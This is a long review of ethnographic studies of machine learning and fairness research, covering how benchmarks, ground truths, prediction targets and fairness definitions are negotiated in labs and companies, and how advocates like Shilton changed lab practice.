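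John cared about individual birds, so he noticed an error that would not have shown up in a count of correctly detected birds. A lending project might benefit in the same way from a debt adviser who knows that some applicants share an address or change their names after a divorce, and can see when the software has mixed them up. Engdahl does not make this comparison, but stresses how much such projects depend on experts from outside the lab. Labs with prestige and good connections get that help more easily, which Engdahl describes as having a social licence.

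### Agreeing on everyday life

The dataset that Engdahl followed for 14 months contains videos from cameras that almost a thousand people in several countries wore on their heads or in their glasses. Its creators presented the activities as unscripted and recorded "in the wild", meaning outside a studio. Engdahl found that the recordings depended on agreements, and that the work people did to make those agreements hold was much less visible.

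First, the creators had to decide what everyday life consists of. They took a list of activities from an annual survey by an American government agency. The survey's categories reflected judgements, such as counting cooking breakfast as a household activity and not as childcare. The list also did not fit the lives of many participants in other countries, so the creators negotiated. A researcher called Jane asked people which of the activities they normally did, and if they mentioned others, such as rock climbing, she asked them to record those too. But she did not want hours of cycling, because repetitive footage was of little use for training models.

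The recording needed further agreements. Tom, a scientist at one of the local sites, and his colleagues held online meetings to explain how to wear the camera and what made a good recording. They drove the equipment to participants' homes, helped them set it up and waited in the car until the participants finished. The creators asked participants to avoid showing tattoos and other identifying details where possible. One participant later described feeling "performance anxiety".

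Two companies in the Global South then labelled the videos. The workers wrote about four million sentences, which the creators estimated took almost 30 years of work. Detailed guidelines defined when an action began and ended and how to describe it, for example as a person slicing an apple. The task did not include describing what the person felt or intended. Two workers described each five-minute section to add detail and correct mistakes. After the release, the creators held a competition with a cash prize. Outside researchers who used the data reported further errors, and the creators corrected them.

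Engdahl concludes that the dataset shows a tidied version of daily life, with more of the kitchen than the toilet or bedroom. Models that researchers develop or compare on it will have had little exposure to messy or morally ambiguous activities.

We can also infer how this might affect particular groups. Suppose a lab uses the benchmark to test a system meant to help disabled people at home. Washing, dressing and using the toilet are among the activities people most often need help with, but they are also among the hardest to record decently. The system could get an excellent score without being tested on them. The creators had good reasons to protect participants' privacy, so adding intimate footage is not an obvious remedy. They could at least state prominently what is missing, so that a later team doesn't treat a high score as evidence of how well a system handles all of daily life.

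This part of the dissertation relies more on interviews and documents than on direct observation. Jane and Tom described recruitment and recording after the fact, so they may have forgotten some negotiations or made them sound more orderly than they were. The written guidelines are firmer evidence, since they show what the creators asked the labellers to do.

### Deciding on the right answers

Researchers test a model by comparing its output with a database of inputs and correct answers. They call this database a ground truth, although people usually have to decide what the correct answers are. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes how one team decided. Jaton was in an image-processing lab at a European technical institute from November 2013 to December 2015, and took part in a project run by two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher. In Gershon and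 Jaton's interview about the research, he said that some lab members welcomed it as a chance to present their work more realistically, so the lab may have been unusually open.

The team was working on saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that attract attention. People disagree about which parts those are, and for years nobody had a ground truth for ordinary photographs. In 2007 another group, Liu and colleagues, simplified the problem by looking only for the single most noticeable object. They selected 20,840 photographs that seemed to contain one such object and had three people draw a rectangle around it in each. They kept the roughly 13,000 photographs where the rectangles overlapped enough and discarded the rest, more than a third, because people disagreed.

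Jaton's team wanted an algorithm that could handle faces and several objects at once. They collected 800 photographs, mostly from the website Flickr, and 632 of them included faces. They discussed the selection in the lab's cafeteria. One member objected to a picture of basketball players because viewers might look at them only after recognising them. Another found it a "real pain" to balance the photographs by the angle of the face, and a colleague suggested including some of each angle without equalising the numbers.

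The team then paid a crowdsourcing company about $950 to have 30 workers draw rectangles around whatever caught their attention. A program kept the areas that enough workers agreed on, and the researchers spent a week tracing the outlines by hand. They used 250 of the photographs to design the algorithm and the rest to test it.

Two common measures for such a test are recall, the share of the correct answers that the algorithm finds, and precision, the share of its findings that are correct. In an example of Jaton's, an algorithm finds 30 of 48 targets and also marks 12 things that are not targets:

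recall = 30 ÷ 48 ≈ 0.63, and precision = 30 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.71

Now suppose that six of the 12 apparent mistakes are background faces that the workers overlooked. Adding them to the ground truth raises precision to 36 ÷ 42 ≈ 0.86 and recall to 36 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.67, without any change to the algorithm.

The team's algorithm beat all its competitors on the new ground truth, but in June 2014 the reviewers at an important conference rejected the paper because they also wanted results on the existing datasets. One of the students told Jaton that this made no sense, because most of those datasets contained no more than ten pictures with faces. Jaton thought the team had left out the comparison mainly because older algorithms would have won on the older data. The reviewers were right to be suspicious of a team that wins only on its own test, but their demand also made it harder to publish research on a different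 question. A year later the team submitted the same work to a smaller conference, presented the ground truth as the main contribution and won a prize for the best short paper.

Jaton concludes that an algorithm inherits its limits from the ground truth behind it, and suggests involving more people in making ground truths, including psychologists, activists and ordinary citizens. He doesn't discuss fairness between groups, but his case suggests where unfairness could arise. In the cafeteria conversations he quotes, the team discusses the size and angle of faces and whether people are famous, but not skin colour, age or sex. He quotes only excerpts, so the team may have discussed these at other times.

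Rules that remove disagreement could be even more important. A lab building a filter for insulting comments might keep only the comments on which nearly all its labellers agree. If a comment insults a minority in a way that most of the labellers don't recognise, they will disagree about it and the lab will drop it. The filter will then do well on a test that no longer includes the hardest cases.

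Some of the team's methods are now outdated. The researchers worked out by hand which features of an image mattered and programmed them, whereas neural networks now learn most of these features from data. Jaton's book *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021) divides the making of an algorithm into building ground truths, programming, and formulating, which means expressing the relationship between inputs and answers mathematically. Neural networks now do much of the formulating, but researchers still need reference answers to evaluate the networks.

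Building those answers has sometimes become a much larger project. Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, studied a consortium that built a benchmark for cancer immunotherapy, and Engdahl's everyday videos needed about 15 local groups. More participants can bring in more points of view, but they also make a mistake harder to undo, since many labs may have used the benchmark by the time anyone finds the error.

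### What builders count as work

In the 1980s and 1990s, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied an earlier kind of AI lab, which built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists such as doctors. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), she reported that the builders used the word "work" very selectively and regularly left things out when they described their own jobs. They studied the specialists in the same selective way. Forsythe thought this helped explain why expert systems often failed suddenly in situations their rules didn't cover. The builders regarded these failures as purely technical.

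For example, a nurse might tell someone building an expert system the rule for a drug dose but not mention that she phones the pharmacist when a chart looks odd. If neither thinks of the phone call as part of the job, the program will include the rule but leave out that step. Forsythe did not claim that such omissions explained every failure, and expert systems also had technical limits.

Forsythe was also a partial insider. One essay in *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection published after she died in 1997, is about doing research in her parents' field. Her familiarity with the field may have helped her understand the labs but also made some of their habits harder to notice.

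The omissions can favour particular groups. Engdahl cites Adam's 1998 study of two AI systems from the same tradition. Their engineers had built in assumptions they took to be universal, and Adam argued that these assumptions came from the engineers' own position as white, middle-class men.

Machine learning labs no longer depend on writing down an expert's rules, so Forsythe's explanation of the failures does not directly apply to them. But people still decide what counts as part of a task. The guidelines for the everyday videos required labellers to describe visible actions but left out intentions, much as the builder in the example would leave out the phone call. A similar habit could affect how labs value fairness work. If researchers regard only coding and experiments as real work, they will see months spent gaining the trust of refused loan applicants as a delay, even though the study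 cannot happen without that trust. This is an inference from Forsythe's findings, which did not concern such projects.

Researchers sometimes question these priorities. At one meeting that Engdahl attended, computer vision scientists discussed the pressure to beat the best existing results. They asked whether doctoral students were learning to be visionaries or producers of papers, and some argued for slower science. Engdahl does not report that the discussion changed what anyone worked on.

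### When AI agents write the code

Little direct evidence still exists on how these routines change when AI agents write the code. Engdahl mostly describes people who wrote and joined code themselves. Ranjit Singh, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, is doing ethnographic fieldwork on how scientists use their judgement when they work with AI tools, including in lab meetings and demonstrations. His project covers science in general, not just machine learning labs. *The Craft of Science with AI* (Data & Society, 2026), the transcript of a public discussion in March, introduces it.

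Agents will probably take over joining components before they take over the meetings where researchers interpret the results. That could make some errors harder to trace. When a colleague asked about the S-shaped movement, the researcher knew the answer from having written that part of the program. If an agent had written it, the researcher might have assumed the model had learned the shape from data. But an agent can log everything it tries, so if the lab saves the log, an observer could also see the versions a student discarded.

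## What have observers seen when fairness itself was the task?

Very few observers have followed researchers whose job was to make machine learning fairer, so there is little direct evidence. Nobody appears to have published a long observation of an academic fairness lab since 2024. The closest account is *Making Algorithms Fair* (2024), in which Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi describe a European research project they belonged to. Fahimi, who has done more of this fieldwork than most, now studies data centres, according to Paderborn University's *Dr. Miriam Fahimi*. Several of the conclusions below depend on the other studies, which took place in companies, in an applied research lab and in a university programme that covered much more than fairness.

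### Two social scientists in a fairness project

The project was NoBIAS, the doctoral network behind the interviews with ten senior researchers. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi were its two social scientists, one a senior researcher and the other a doctoral student. They took part in the project's work, kept field notes and drew on interviews. In February 2022 they also e-mailed the other 14 doctoral students (12 in computer science and two in law) six questions about their motives, methods and what they thought might change as a result. All 14 replied.

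The project hired its students between August 2020 and March 2021. Because of the pandemic, they could not meet in person for the first year and a half, and each became an expert in one small part of the problem. One checked datasets for imbalances and added constraints to training. Another tried to formalise how people perceive protected attributes so that an algorithm could account for it. Others worked on bias in images or in software that detects deepfakes. These tasks were doable because a student could improve one tool by the standards of one discipline without having to agree on anything with the rest of the project.

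Many of the students doubted that this was enough. They asked whether removing every bias from an algorithm would make the situation where people used it fair. One computer science student wrote that the field sometimes wants to "measure the un-measurable", and that purely technical work continues the harms it is supposed to reduce. But the students were writing to two social scientists whose views they could guess. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi think this may be one reason the replies stressed the limits of technical work so much.

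The project had narrowed its options in its job advertisement, before any students arrived. The advertisement promised new methods for AI decisions without bias, with ethical and legal considerations built into "the design of technical solutions". Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi call this text a compromise between the partners that affected whom the project could recruit and what it could publish. The wording made building an unbiased dataset seem a much more obvious task than asking who gains power from an algorithm.

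The proposal did leave the social scientists room for their own research, because its writers had learned from an earlier project to word the social scientists' tasks carefully. In that project, the ethnographer had to make sure that the computer scientists' technology would be useful in its intended setting. Other project members had already chosen the technology, which left little room for open-ended observation.

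### One word, several meanings

Early in the project, Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi felt that their colleagues expected them to help find a shared definition of fairness. The project never adopted one. Its members discussed the question often, without much confrontation, and agreed to let "fairness" and "bias" mean different things in different contexts. The same person could use "fairness" to mean gender-just decisions in one piece of work and the correction of an unrepresentative set of images in another.

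An invented example shows what this flexibility made possible. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, and a lender manages to approve exactly those people. One student compares the approval rates of all applicants, and another compares the rates among applicants who would repay:

All applicants: 80/100 − 60/100 = 0.20

Applicants who would repay: 80/80 − 60/60 = 0

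The first student reports a gap of 20 percentage points and the second reports none. If the project had required a single definition, one of them might have had to change thesis topics. Because it didn't, both can publish, attend the same workshops and tell the funder that they work on fairness.

Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi argue that this flexibility was necessary for cooperation, because one person's idea of fairness rarely carried over into another discipline. They also cite Ávila and colleagues, who take the opposite view that a field with such inconsistent ideas of fairness is not producing fairer decisions. Some project members also wanted a standard. One student complained that computer scientists could not agree on a definition, and then wondered whether one existed.

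Both views can be right. Researchers can leave the question open because they do not have to approve or refuse anyone. A lender does, so someone there has to decide whether the 20-point gap matters. The chapter shows that people continued to work together, but gives little sign that anyone changed a method because a colleague understood fairness differently. Cooperation may have been easy partly because it required little of them.

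### Going beyond the doctorate

Some students tried to do more than their own topics required. One started a feminist reading group, which most of the others eventually joined. Another took part in debates about fairness on Twitter. Students and senior researchers also pushed for critical speakers at training events. These and other small decisions, such as what to write in a report, brought alternative ideas of fairness into the project. For some members, fairness came to include how the project divided money among computer science, law and social science, and how much say junior researchers had.

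The project accommodated these efforts without much trouble, and one of its reports to its funder even mentioned the reading group the students had organised for themselves. But the students still had to satisfy the same examiners. "After all, we all will be assessed as computer scientists," one wrote, and publications with other disciplines might be of little immediate use in their doctoral programmes. They also had to develop solutions for industry partners.

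Some students questioned whether machine learning should make decisions about people at all, but they kept building algorithms. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi think it would be very unusual, and perhaps impossible, to get a computer science doctorate in this area without a new algorithm to test or apply. In Fujimura's terms, the university was part of the social world that the work had to satisfy. More time or money would not have removed this requirement.

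### What taking part added

In the interviews with senior researchers, Fahimi and colleagues had found similar obstacles, such as partners' demands and pressure to publish, and suggested that a loose idea of fairness helps groups cooperate. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi co-wrote both studies and most participants in both came from the same network.

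Taking part did let Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi see smaller decisions, such as the wording of a job advertisement or the choice of speakers for a summer school. They noticed these because they had a stake in them, while a professor looking back over several projects is unlikely to mention them. They also heard from doctoral students, whom the interview study left out, and could follow people's growing frustration with narrow technical fixes. They warn, though, that their account is arranged by theme and does not always follow the order of events.

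Being insiders was also a disadvantage, because they had reasons to want the collaboration to succeed and the grant that funded the project also funded their chapter. Much of the evidence they quote comes from the e-mailed answers, which are closer to a survey than to observation. They don't describe a meeting where somebody had to choose between two conflicting definitions of fairness. The most detailed account of people making such a choice comes from a company.

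### From a good customer to a credit score

In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how a data science team decided what its model should predict. One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company from June to November 2017, conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes.

The quantity a model predicts is its target variable. An employer may want to find good employees, but a model cannot predict "good" until someone defines it by something measurable, such as sales figures. Passi and Barocas explain that the choice of target can create unfairness in three ways. The target may be more common in one group than another, or harder to predict for one group. The records may also measure it less accurately for some people, as when police arrests stand in for crimes. The last problem is especially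 hard to detect because researchers usually test the model on the same kind of records, so a model that repeats the records' errors can look accurate.

Sometimes the goal itself favours one group. Passi and Barocas cite a calculation about American universities that use financial aid to attract students who can pay. Instead of giving one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000 a year, a university can offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Each still pays $15,000 a year, so over four years the university gains:

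4 students × $15,000 × 4 years = $240,000

A model that predicts who will respond to a discount serves this goal, even if it predicts equally well for every group. The university could have asked a different question, such as how to admit the most diverse class that would still reach a certain graduation rate.

At the company Passi and Barocas studied, nobody started with such a precise goal. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people who wanted a car loan but had a poor credit score or short credit history. It sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. The project manager, Brian, wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would remain customers.

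The business staff first had to decide what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and narrowed this down to how likely the person was to buy a car or get a loan there. Dealers had different rules for approving loans, so the business staff and the data scientists settled on a matching problem, in which the model would send each person to the dealer most likely to lend to them.

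The data scientists then found that they could not build this model. Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, because they had little reason to. The data scientists asked the business staff to collect more of this information, and meanwhile both teams looked for a substitute in the data they already had.

About a tenth of the leads came with an approximate credit score, such as 476–525. Federal law did not let CarCorp get exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. Suppliers used different, overlapping ranges, which a data scientist called Alex had to reconcile. To make this easier, CarCorp's business analysts suggested sorting everyone into two categories, above and below 500, because market research, and to some extent word of mouth, indicated that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan.

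| What made a lead good | Who decided | Why | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person brings the dealer business | CarCorp's business staff | They wanted to keep the dealers as customers | Not yet clear |
| A particular dealer is likely to lend to the person | The business staff and the data scientists | Dealers approved loans in different ways | People whom dealers had tended to refuse |
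| The person's credit score is above 500 | The business analysts, and the data scientists who adopted their threshold | They had too few records of dealers' decisions | Everyone below 500, including people whom some dealers would have accepted |

The new version did not work either. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, on both sides of the threshold, and Alex's models could separate them only slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax statistics for each postal area did not help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau but could not tell whether it would be useful without paying for it first. The company stopped the project two months later.

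Two invented applicants show what the change of target could have meant. One has a score of 480 and a steady job, and a nearby dealer often lends to people like her. The matching model would have sent her details to that dealer, but under the threshold no dealer would have seen them. The other has a score of 520 and comes from a neighbourhood that dealers usually avoid. The matching model would have learned to avoid it too, but the threshold would have sent his details to dealers who might have reconsidered. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. Matching gives more people a chance of a loan, while the threshold may weaken dealers' existing biases.

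A standard fairness test of the finished model could miss all this. It might show that the model recognised scores above 500 equally well for men and women, without checking whether people below 500 should be excluded. According to Passi and Barocas, the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice, and missing data, cost and technical convenience influenced it much more. The company abandoned the model, so these effects on borrowers are predictions. The paper does not estimate how many people either version would have excluded, or from which groups.

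University labs often don't choose the prediction target themselves. A researcher who downloads the Adult dataset usually keeps the income target that came with it. An observer in the lab would see how its members correct the model but not how the target was chosen, because that happened decades ago.

### The same practice in interviews

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied the same kind of decision in *Measurement as Bricolage* by interviewing 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare. Eight worked in industry, six in academia and one in both, so the study is somewhat closer to university labs than the CarCorp case is.

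Each interview lasted about an hour. Participants first described how they had chosen a target in a real project, then did an exercise based on an invented one. For example, they had to decide how to predict which students were "academically at-risk", using a list of available data. The interviewer then showed them charts of how well models could predict each possible target and asked whether they had changed their minds.

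Bricolage means making something out of whatever is available. Participants wanted a target that captured what they cared about, which Guerdan and colleagues call validity. They also wanted one that a model could predict well and that was simple, affordable and easy to use elsewhere. If a target failed on one of these points, they changed it. Guerdan and colleagues call replacing one target with another "swapping" and give CarCorp's change to credit scores as an example. "Piggybacking" means copying a target from earlier work. One participant building a model for university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's average grade would be above 3.0 because other teams had done so.

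Participants were more willing to compromise on validity than on prediction. Several had a fixed minimum for predictive performance. To decide whether a project should continue, one used a cutoff of 0.7 on a common measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. None of the criteria for validity was that strict, and Guerdan and colleagues think this is because a single number can summarise performance but not validity.

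This difference could matter a lot for fairness. Suppose a hospital uses medical costs to estimate which patients most need extra care. Two patients are equally ill, but one lives far from a clinic, goes less often and costs $4,000 a year instead of $8,000. A model could predict both patients' costs perfectly and still rate the distant patient's need at half the other's. If patients from one group more often live far from a clinic, the model will underestimate that group's needs, and its accuracy at predicting costs will not reveal the error.

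But some compromises on validity are deliberate. A participant who worked on an online maths tutor could have got better data by testing pupils more often, but did not recommend this because it would have taken time away from lessons. The participant accepted an imperfect target partly because the stakes were low, and would have applied a different standard to university admissions.

Because Guerdan and colleagues had 15 participants in two sectors, they could see that people repeatedly made similar compromises, which no single case can show. Their exercise also let them hear how people reasoned about a new problem, so they didn't have to rely only on participants' memories. But the participants did the exercise alone, with data someone else had selected, and without a manager or a budget.

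At CarCorp, the business analysts suggested using 500 as the threshold. An interview with Alex alone might have revealed that a data scientist swapped one target for another, but not who had suggested the new one. Passi and Barocas could also compare people's explanations of the failure with what had happened. Alex blamed the data. Ron, a business analyst, said that people have bad credit for too many different reasons for a model to tell them apart. His explanation fits only the last version of the problem, predicting credit scores, and leaves out the original question of which dealer would lend to whom.

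Passi and Barocas used interviews as well as observation, so their study does not contrast sharply with interview studies. The field notes they quote are from June 2017, but the quoted interviews with Brian and Ron are from November, when the project seems to have been over for some time. Their account of how CarCorp first defined quality therefore depends partly on memory too. They could show how the question changed because they had both kinds of evidence.

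### A company that deleted gender

The credit-scoring company where Fahimi did her fieldwork had deleted gender from its data, and neither she nor the staff could easily say how gender related to the scores. In *(Un)Folding Algorithmic Fairness*, Fahimi adds that the deletion altered the algorithm in ways that also changed what counted as a good prediction.

The difficulty is easier to understand with an invented example. Suppose a lender's model cannot see gender but does see whether people work full time, and approves 70 per cent of full-time and 40 per cent of part-time workers. If 10 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women work part time, the approval rates are:

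Men: (0.9 × 70%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 67%

Women: (0.6 × 70%) + (0.4 × 40%) = 58%

The gender gap is nine percentage points, even though the model never used gender. If the lender has deleted the gender column, it cannot calculate the gap from its own records. Removing a protected attribute is probably the easiest fairness measure, but it makes the effect of every later measure harder to check. A university lab that received the lender's data would have the same problem.

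Fahimi and Kinder-Kurlanda studied a credit agency's public explanation tool and named "opaque pasts" as one source of friction in making a scoring system transparent. A column that somebody deleted years ago seems a plausible example. Fahimi's conclusions about gender come from a short fellowship report that doesn't describe the meetings or calculations behind them, so they are weaker evidence than the CarCorp case, where readers can follow the decisions one by one.

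### How criticism becomes part of the method

In *The Objective Function*, Moss (2021) argues that machine learning researchers tend to absorb criticism in a way that leaves them in control. Moss did nearly two years of fieldwork, mainly among people who apply machine learning to practical problems. The sites included an applied research lab in New York, two data science bootcamps and several conferences.

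The title refers to the objective function, the formula that a model is trained to optimize. At a meeting in the spring of 2018, members of the New York lab discussed what kind of product would best show off a new technique. Markus, a senior researcher, told them that "your objective function is subjective", and that the better they could describe their objective, the easier it would be to automate the rest. Moss uses this remark to show that researchers are free to choose the goal, but can then present the way they pursue it as objective.

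Fairness can enter the formula in the same way. In a simplified, invented version, training tries to make this total as small as possible:

total = error rate + λ × approval gap

The number λ (lambda) determines how much the gap counts. Model X has an error rate of 0.10 and a gap of 0.15, while model Y has an error rate of 0.13 and a gap of 0.05. If λ is 0.2, X scores 0.13 and Y scores 0.14, so X wins. If λ is 0.5, X scores 0.175 and Y scores 0.155, so Y wins. The switch happens at 0.3. Critics may have persuaded the lab to include the gap, but the lab or its partner still chooses λ. An applicant who complained that nobody would hear her appeal may still have that problem after the gap shrinks.

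Moss concludes that even when the field accepts responsibility for harm, it resists accountability to anyone outside it. Moss also argues that automation preserves the power of courts, hospitals and banks, even though it may seem to threaten the judges, doctors and loan officers who work for them. The NoBIAS reading group fits this argument fairly well, since it began as an attempt to look beyond the project's technical aims and was later included in a report on the project's activities.

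The argument is persuasive about what a formula leaves out, but it could become impossible to disprove. If a lab that ignores its critics is unaccountable, and a lab that changes its methods has merely absorbed the criticism, no response would count as genuine. A fairer test would be whether somebody outside the lab can change the goal or stop the project. The argument also risks undervaluing technical improvements. If model Y approves some creditworthy women whom model X would have refused, those women have gained something important, even though the lender chose λ.

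### Ethics among university data scientists

Tanweer's *Data science of the social* (2018) gives a more sympathetic account of how researchers respond to ethical criticism. The dissertation draws on three years of fieldwork among data scientists at the University of Washington. Part of it concerns Data Science for Social Good, an annual summer programme in which teams worked on public problems. The people Tanweer studied regarded the ethical crisis in data science as one of their main concerns, although they were not working in a fairness lab.

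Tanweer calls them vernacular theorists, people who develop their own ideas about how technology and society affect each other without using the language of academic theory. Some mainly wanted to prevent harm, while others wanted to give people more power. They also differed over whether to focus on the product or the process of making it. Tanweer identifies four approaches, which treat data science as ethical convention, interrogation, innovation or participation.

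Tanweer uses two summer projects as examples of ethical convention and ethical innovation. In the first, a team working on transport drew a diagram of the biases in its data and analysed who had a stake in the project. In the second, a team preparing data about pavements had to consider how far people's surroundings cause disability, and it discussed several ways to represent kerb ramps, including irregular ramps. This choice may affect who can use a map. If the data record only whether a ramp exists, for instance, the map may send a wheelchair user to one that is too steep.

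The pavement team was better placed than a lab that downloads a standard dataset, because it could still change the categories. Its project was also temporary, as the programme's projects generally were. Tanweer found that short projects let universities experiment with new roles, such as mediating between businesses and government and reducing risks for their partners. The projects also supplied skilled labour. Such projects make ethical work easier to start, but a summer is too short to find out whether the map serves people with disabilities better.

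Moss and Tanweer disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they ask different questions. Tanweer asks how practitioners think about ethics, and Moss asks whether outsiders can hold them to account. A team may think carefully about wheelchair users without giving them any power over the result. The settings also differ, and people who join a programme for social good have probably thought about ethics more than most data scientists.

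The grant that supported the university's data science programme also funded Tanweer, and the staff welcomed the ethnographers. Kinder-Kurlanda and Fahimi belonged to the project they observed. Both academic accounts therefore come from groups that had accepted a critical observer, and a less welcoming lab might have responded to criticism differently.

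## What has helped labs make room for this work?

There are many recommendations for fairness researchers, but few people have checked whether following one changed what a lab did, such as which data it collected, which question it asked or what it built. A workshop, a new form or a good discussion can leave all of these unchanged. A few attempts to change labs have left enough evidence to tell whether they did, although most of them concerned privacy or the wider effects of research rather than fairness in machine learning.

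### A social scientist in a phone-sensing lab

Katie Shilton joined the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing (CENS) at the University of California, Los Angeles, as a doctoral student in information studies. The lab wrote software that used mobile phones to collect data about people. One application recorded a person's location every 30 seconds to estimate their exposure to air pollution and the carbon footprint of their driving. The lab had hired Shilton to work on privacy with its roughly 30 students, staff and faculty, so she was trying to change the lab while she studied it. She spent at least ten hours a week there, drafted privacy policies, helped to organise focus groups and wrote papers with the students.

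The students had to meet strict deadlines and publish quickly, and they sometimes saw attention to values such as privacy as an obstacle. They were also supposed to build new systems, so they thought more about algorithms and storage than about the data. When Shilton asked who was in charge of a project's data, the answers were often vague.

In *Technology Development with an Agenda*, Shilton (2010) proposed four signs that an intervention like hers has worked: the advocate becomes a member of the team, values become a normal topic in design meetings, designers begin to see values as a source of ideas, and the technology itself changes. The last sign is the most convincing, because the first three can happen without any change to the technology.

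Shilton used the term "values levers" for work practices that opened discussions of values and made those values seem important to the design. Her dissertation, *Building Values into the Design of Pervasive Mobile Technologies* (Shilton, 2011), discusses eight of them, including testing software inside the lab, working across disciplines and getting funding. It distinguishes levers that a lab already has from those that somebody introduces. A lab with little spare time will probably find the existing ones easier to use, because they add hardly any articulation work.

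### From self-testing to a data vault

CENS members routinely tried new systems on themselves before giving them to outsiders. One student let a colleague's software track them for a week or two, and the colleague remarked, "You just stay at home for a week". The student felt watched, and later told Shilton that the same tracking by a company would be frightening. Another developer had shown little interest in privacy until a test of a health application, when they read its questions and e-mailed the team, "I now understand how critical privacy is for such an application."

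These experiences helped the group agree that privacy should be a design principle. The group also came to understand privacy differently. One computer science student had thought privacy was about security protocols, which were outside the student's field, but became interested after realising that it could mean giving people control over their data.

That idea changed the lab's technology. In the early systems, a phone sent its data straight to the lab's servers. CENS then began to build a Personal Data Vault, protected storage where people could collect and interpret their own data before deciding what to share. Lab members, including Shilton, published a conference paper about it in 2010. The students could therefore work on privacy and still publish, which probably made the idea much easier to pursue.

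This is good evidence that the work changed, but how much self-testing contributed is less clear, because the lab's leaders already cared about privacy and Shilton was also promoting it. She had a stake in the project she was assessing. The vault was still under development in 2010, so her account doesn't show whether it protected anyone.

Self-testing might be less useful in fairness research than in privacy research. Everyone in a lab has movements they might want to keep private, but a lending model may work well for all of them, so they are poor stand-ins for the applicants it rejects.

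Working with statisticians may be easier to copy. At CENS, statisticians came to the weekly meetings and kept asking what the data meant, which led to debates about how to represent and share the data. Clients asked similar questions but often missed these meetings, and the designers considered clients' interests different from their own. In a fairness lab, a statistician might ask why 50 people have disappeared from a dataset. The lab would then have someone responsible for such questions, but it would need to find a colleague whose own work benefits from attending.

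### A form that worked and one that didn't

CENS also required students to complete an ethics review before they could borrow phones for a study. They had to write consent forms and consider letting participants inspect and delete their data. Shilton found that this led students to regularly think hard about consent.

The university's ethics committee also made students think about confidentiality, but they mostly treated the committee as a hurdle and left much of the writing to an administrator. One student was especially scornful because the committee had approved what the student considered the most invasive possible project and objected only to forms not kept in a locked cabinet. The committee's rules occasionally led students to reconsider how they collected data, but more often students resented them.

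Both reviews involved paperwork, but the lab's own review worked better. It asked about features that students could build, such as a delete button, and came from people who understood the system. A fairness lab could copy it with little effort by asking students, before they train a model, which groups they have merged and who might object. Someone still has to read the answers, or students will soon give the same one every time.

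### Dependence on one person

A committed advocate removes several constraints at once by bringing a lab expertise, contacts and the time to use them. For a cycling application, Shilton volunteered to coordinate several rounds of meetings with local cyclists, the kind of work that busy students often drop first. Someone still has to do that work, though, and Shilton described the length of her commitment as unsustainable.

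The advocate thought a shorter stay could work if an advocate was in the lab often enough, since she had begun to influence projects after only a month or two. The support of the lab's leaders mattered more. They welcomed her, came to the meetings of well-funded projects and could change a student's research direction through persuasion, authority and money, though most students told her they made their own choices. The same advocate would probably achieve much less in a lab whose head has no interest in fairness.

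An advocate can also start to think like the rest of the team. Shilton had been arguing for collecting less data, but once surprised herself by suggesting that a health project track people continuously. She thought such flexibility stopped colleagues from seeing her as a nag, but that answering to a dissertation committee of mostly social scientists kept her from giving up too much.

The cycling project also shows that a lab can include people and still not learn what it needs to know. In *Blended, not Bossy*, Shilton and Anderson report that very few cyclists in the focus groups worried about privacy, and some developers concluded that users didn't care. But the prototypes showed only the screens, so it wasn't obvious that the system would hold a record of where people lived and worked, which others could steal or sell. Similarly, in a lending project, refused applicants who see only a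 clear explanation screen may approve of it without knowing which data the lender used. Shilton and Anderson also warn that a team with a values advocate may use that person as an excuse to leave users out.

### "That's not an architecture problem"

Shilton then tried a similar approach in a very different project. Named Data Networking (NDN) was an attempt to replace the basic rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. Shilton (2015), in *That's Not An Architecture Problem!*, compares the two:

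| | CENS | NDN |
|---|---|---|
| What the team designed | Phone applications | The internet's underlying architecture |
| Where the team worked | One lab | Ten US universities |
| Shilton's field notes | Over 200 hours | Over 50 hours |
| Interviews | 30 | 13 |
| Testing of prototypes | Common practice | Possible from about the third year of funding |

When she raised privacy, equity or intellectual freedom, team members often replied that these were problems for application developers. One of the project's leaders wrote, "This is not an NDN problem; it's an applications problem." Many doubted that a network's architecture could embody any values except technical ones.

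Shilton gives three main reasons for the resistance. The team was scattered, and its occasional in-person meetings were mostly formal presentations, so people had few chances for the casual conversations that build trust. The architecture was meant to serve almost any user and purpose, which made it hard to picture anyone it might harm. The team also had to make important decisions, such as how to name data, before it had a prototype to try.

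The engineers were partly right, because nobody can settle every future use of the internet in its basic rules. But some of their choices restricted what others could do later. For example, adding a standard time stamp to every piece of data would improve security, but it would depend on every machine being able to get the standard time. Linking data names to existing institutions would make sources easier to trust, but it might also make it easier to prioritize data from powerful institutions.

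Some levers did get the team to consider ethical questions. A legal scholar's talk on government wiretapping started a debate about whether the design should support it. Thinking about communication between cars led the team to discuss equity, because the network has to prioritise some data when capacity is short. Staff who installed webcams in their office realised that the network would store copies of the images on many servers. They pointed the cameras at the ceiling or out of the window, which protected the people in the office but didn't change the network's architecture.

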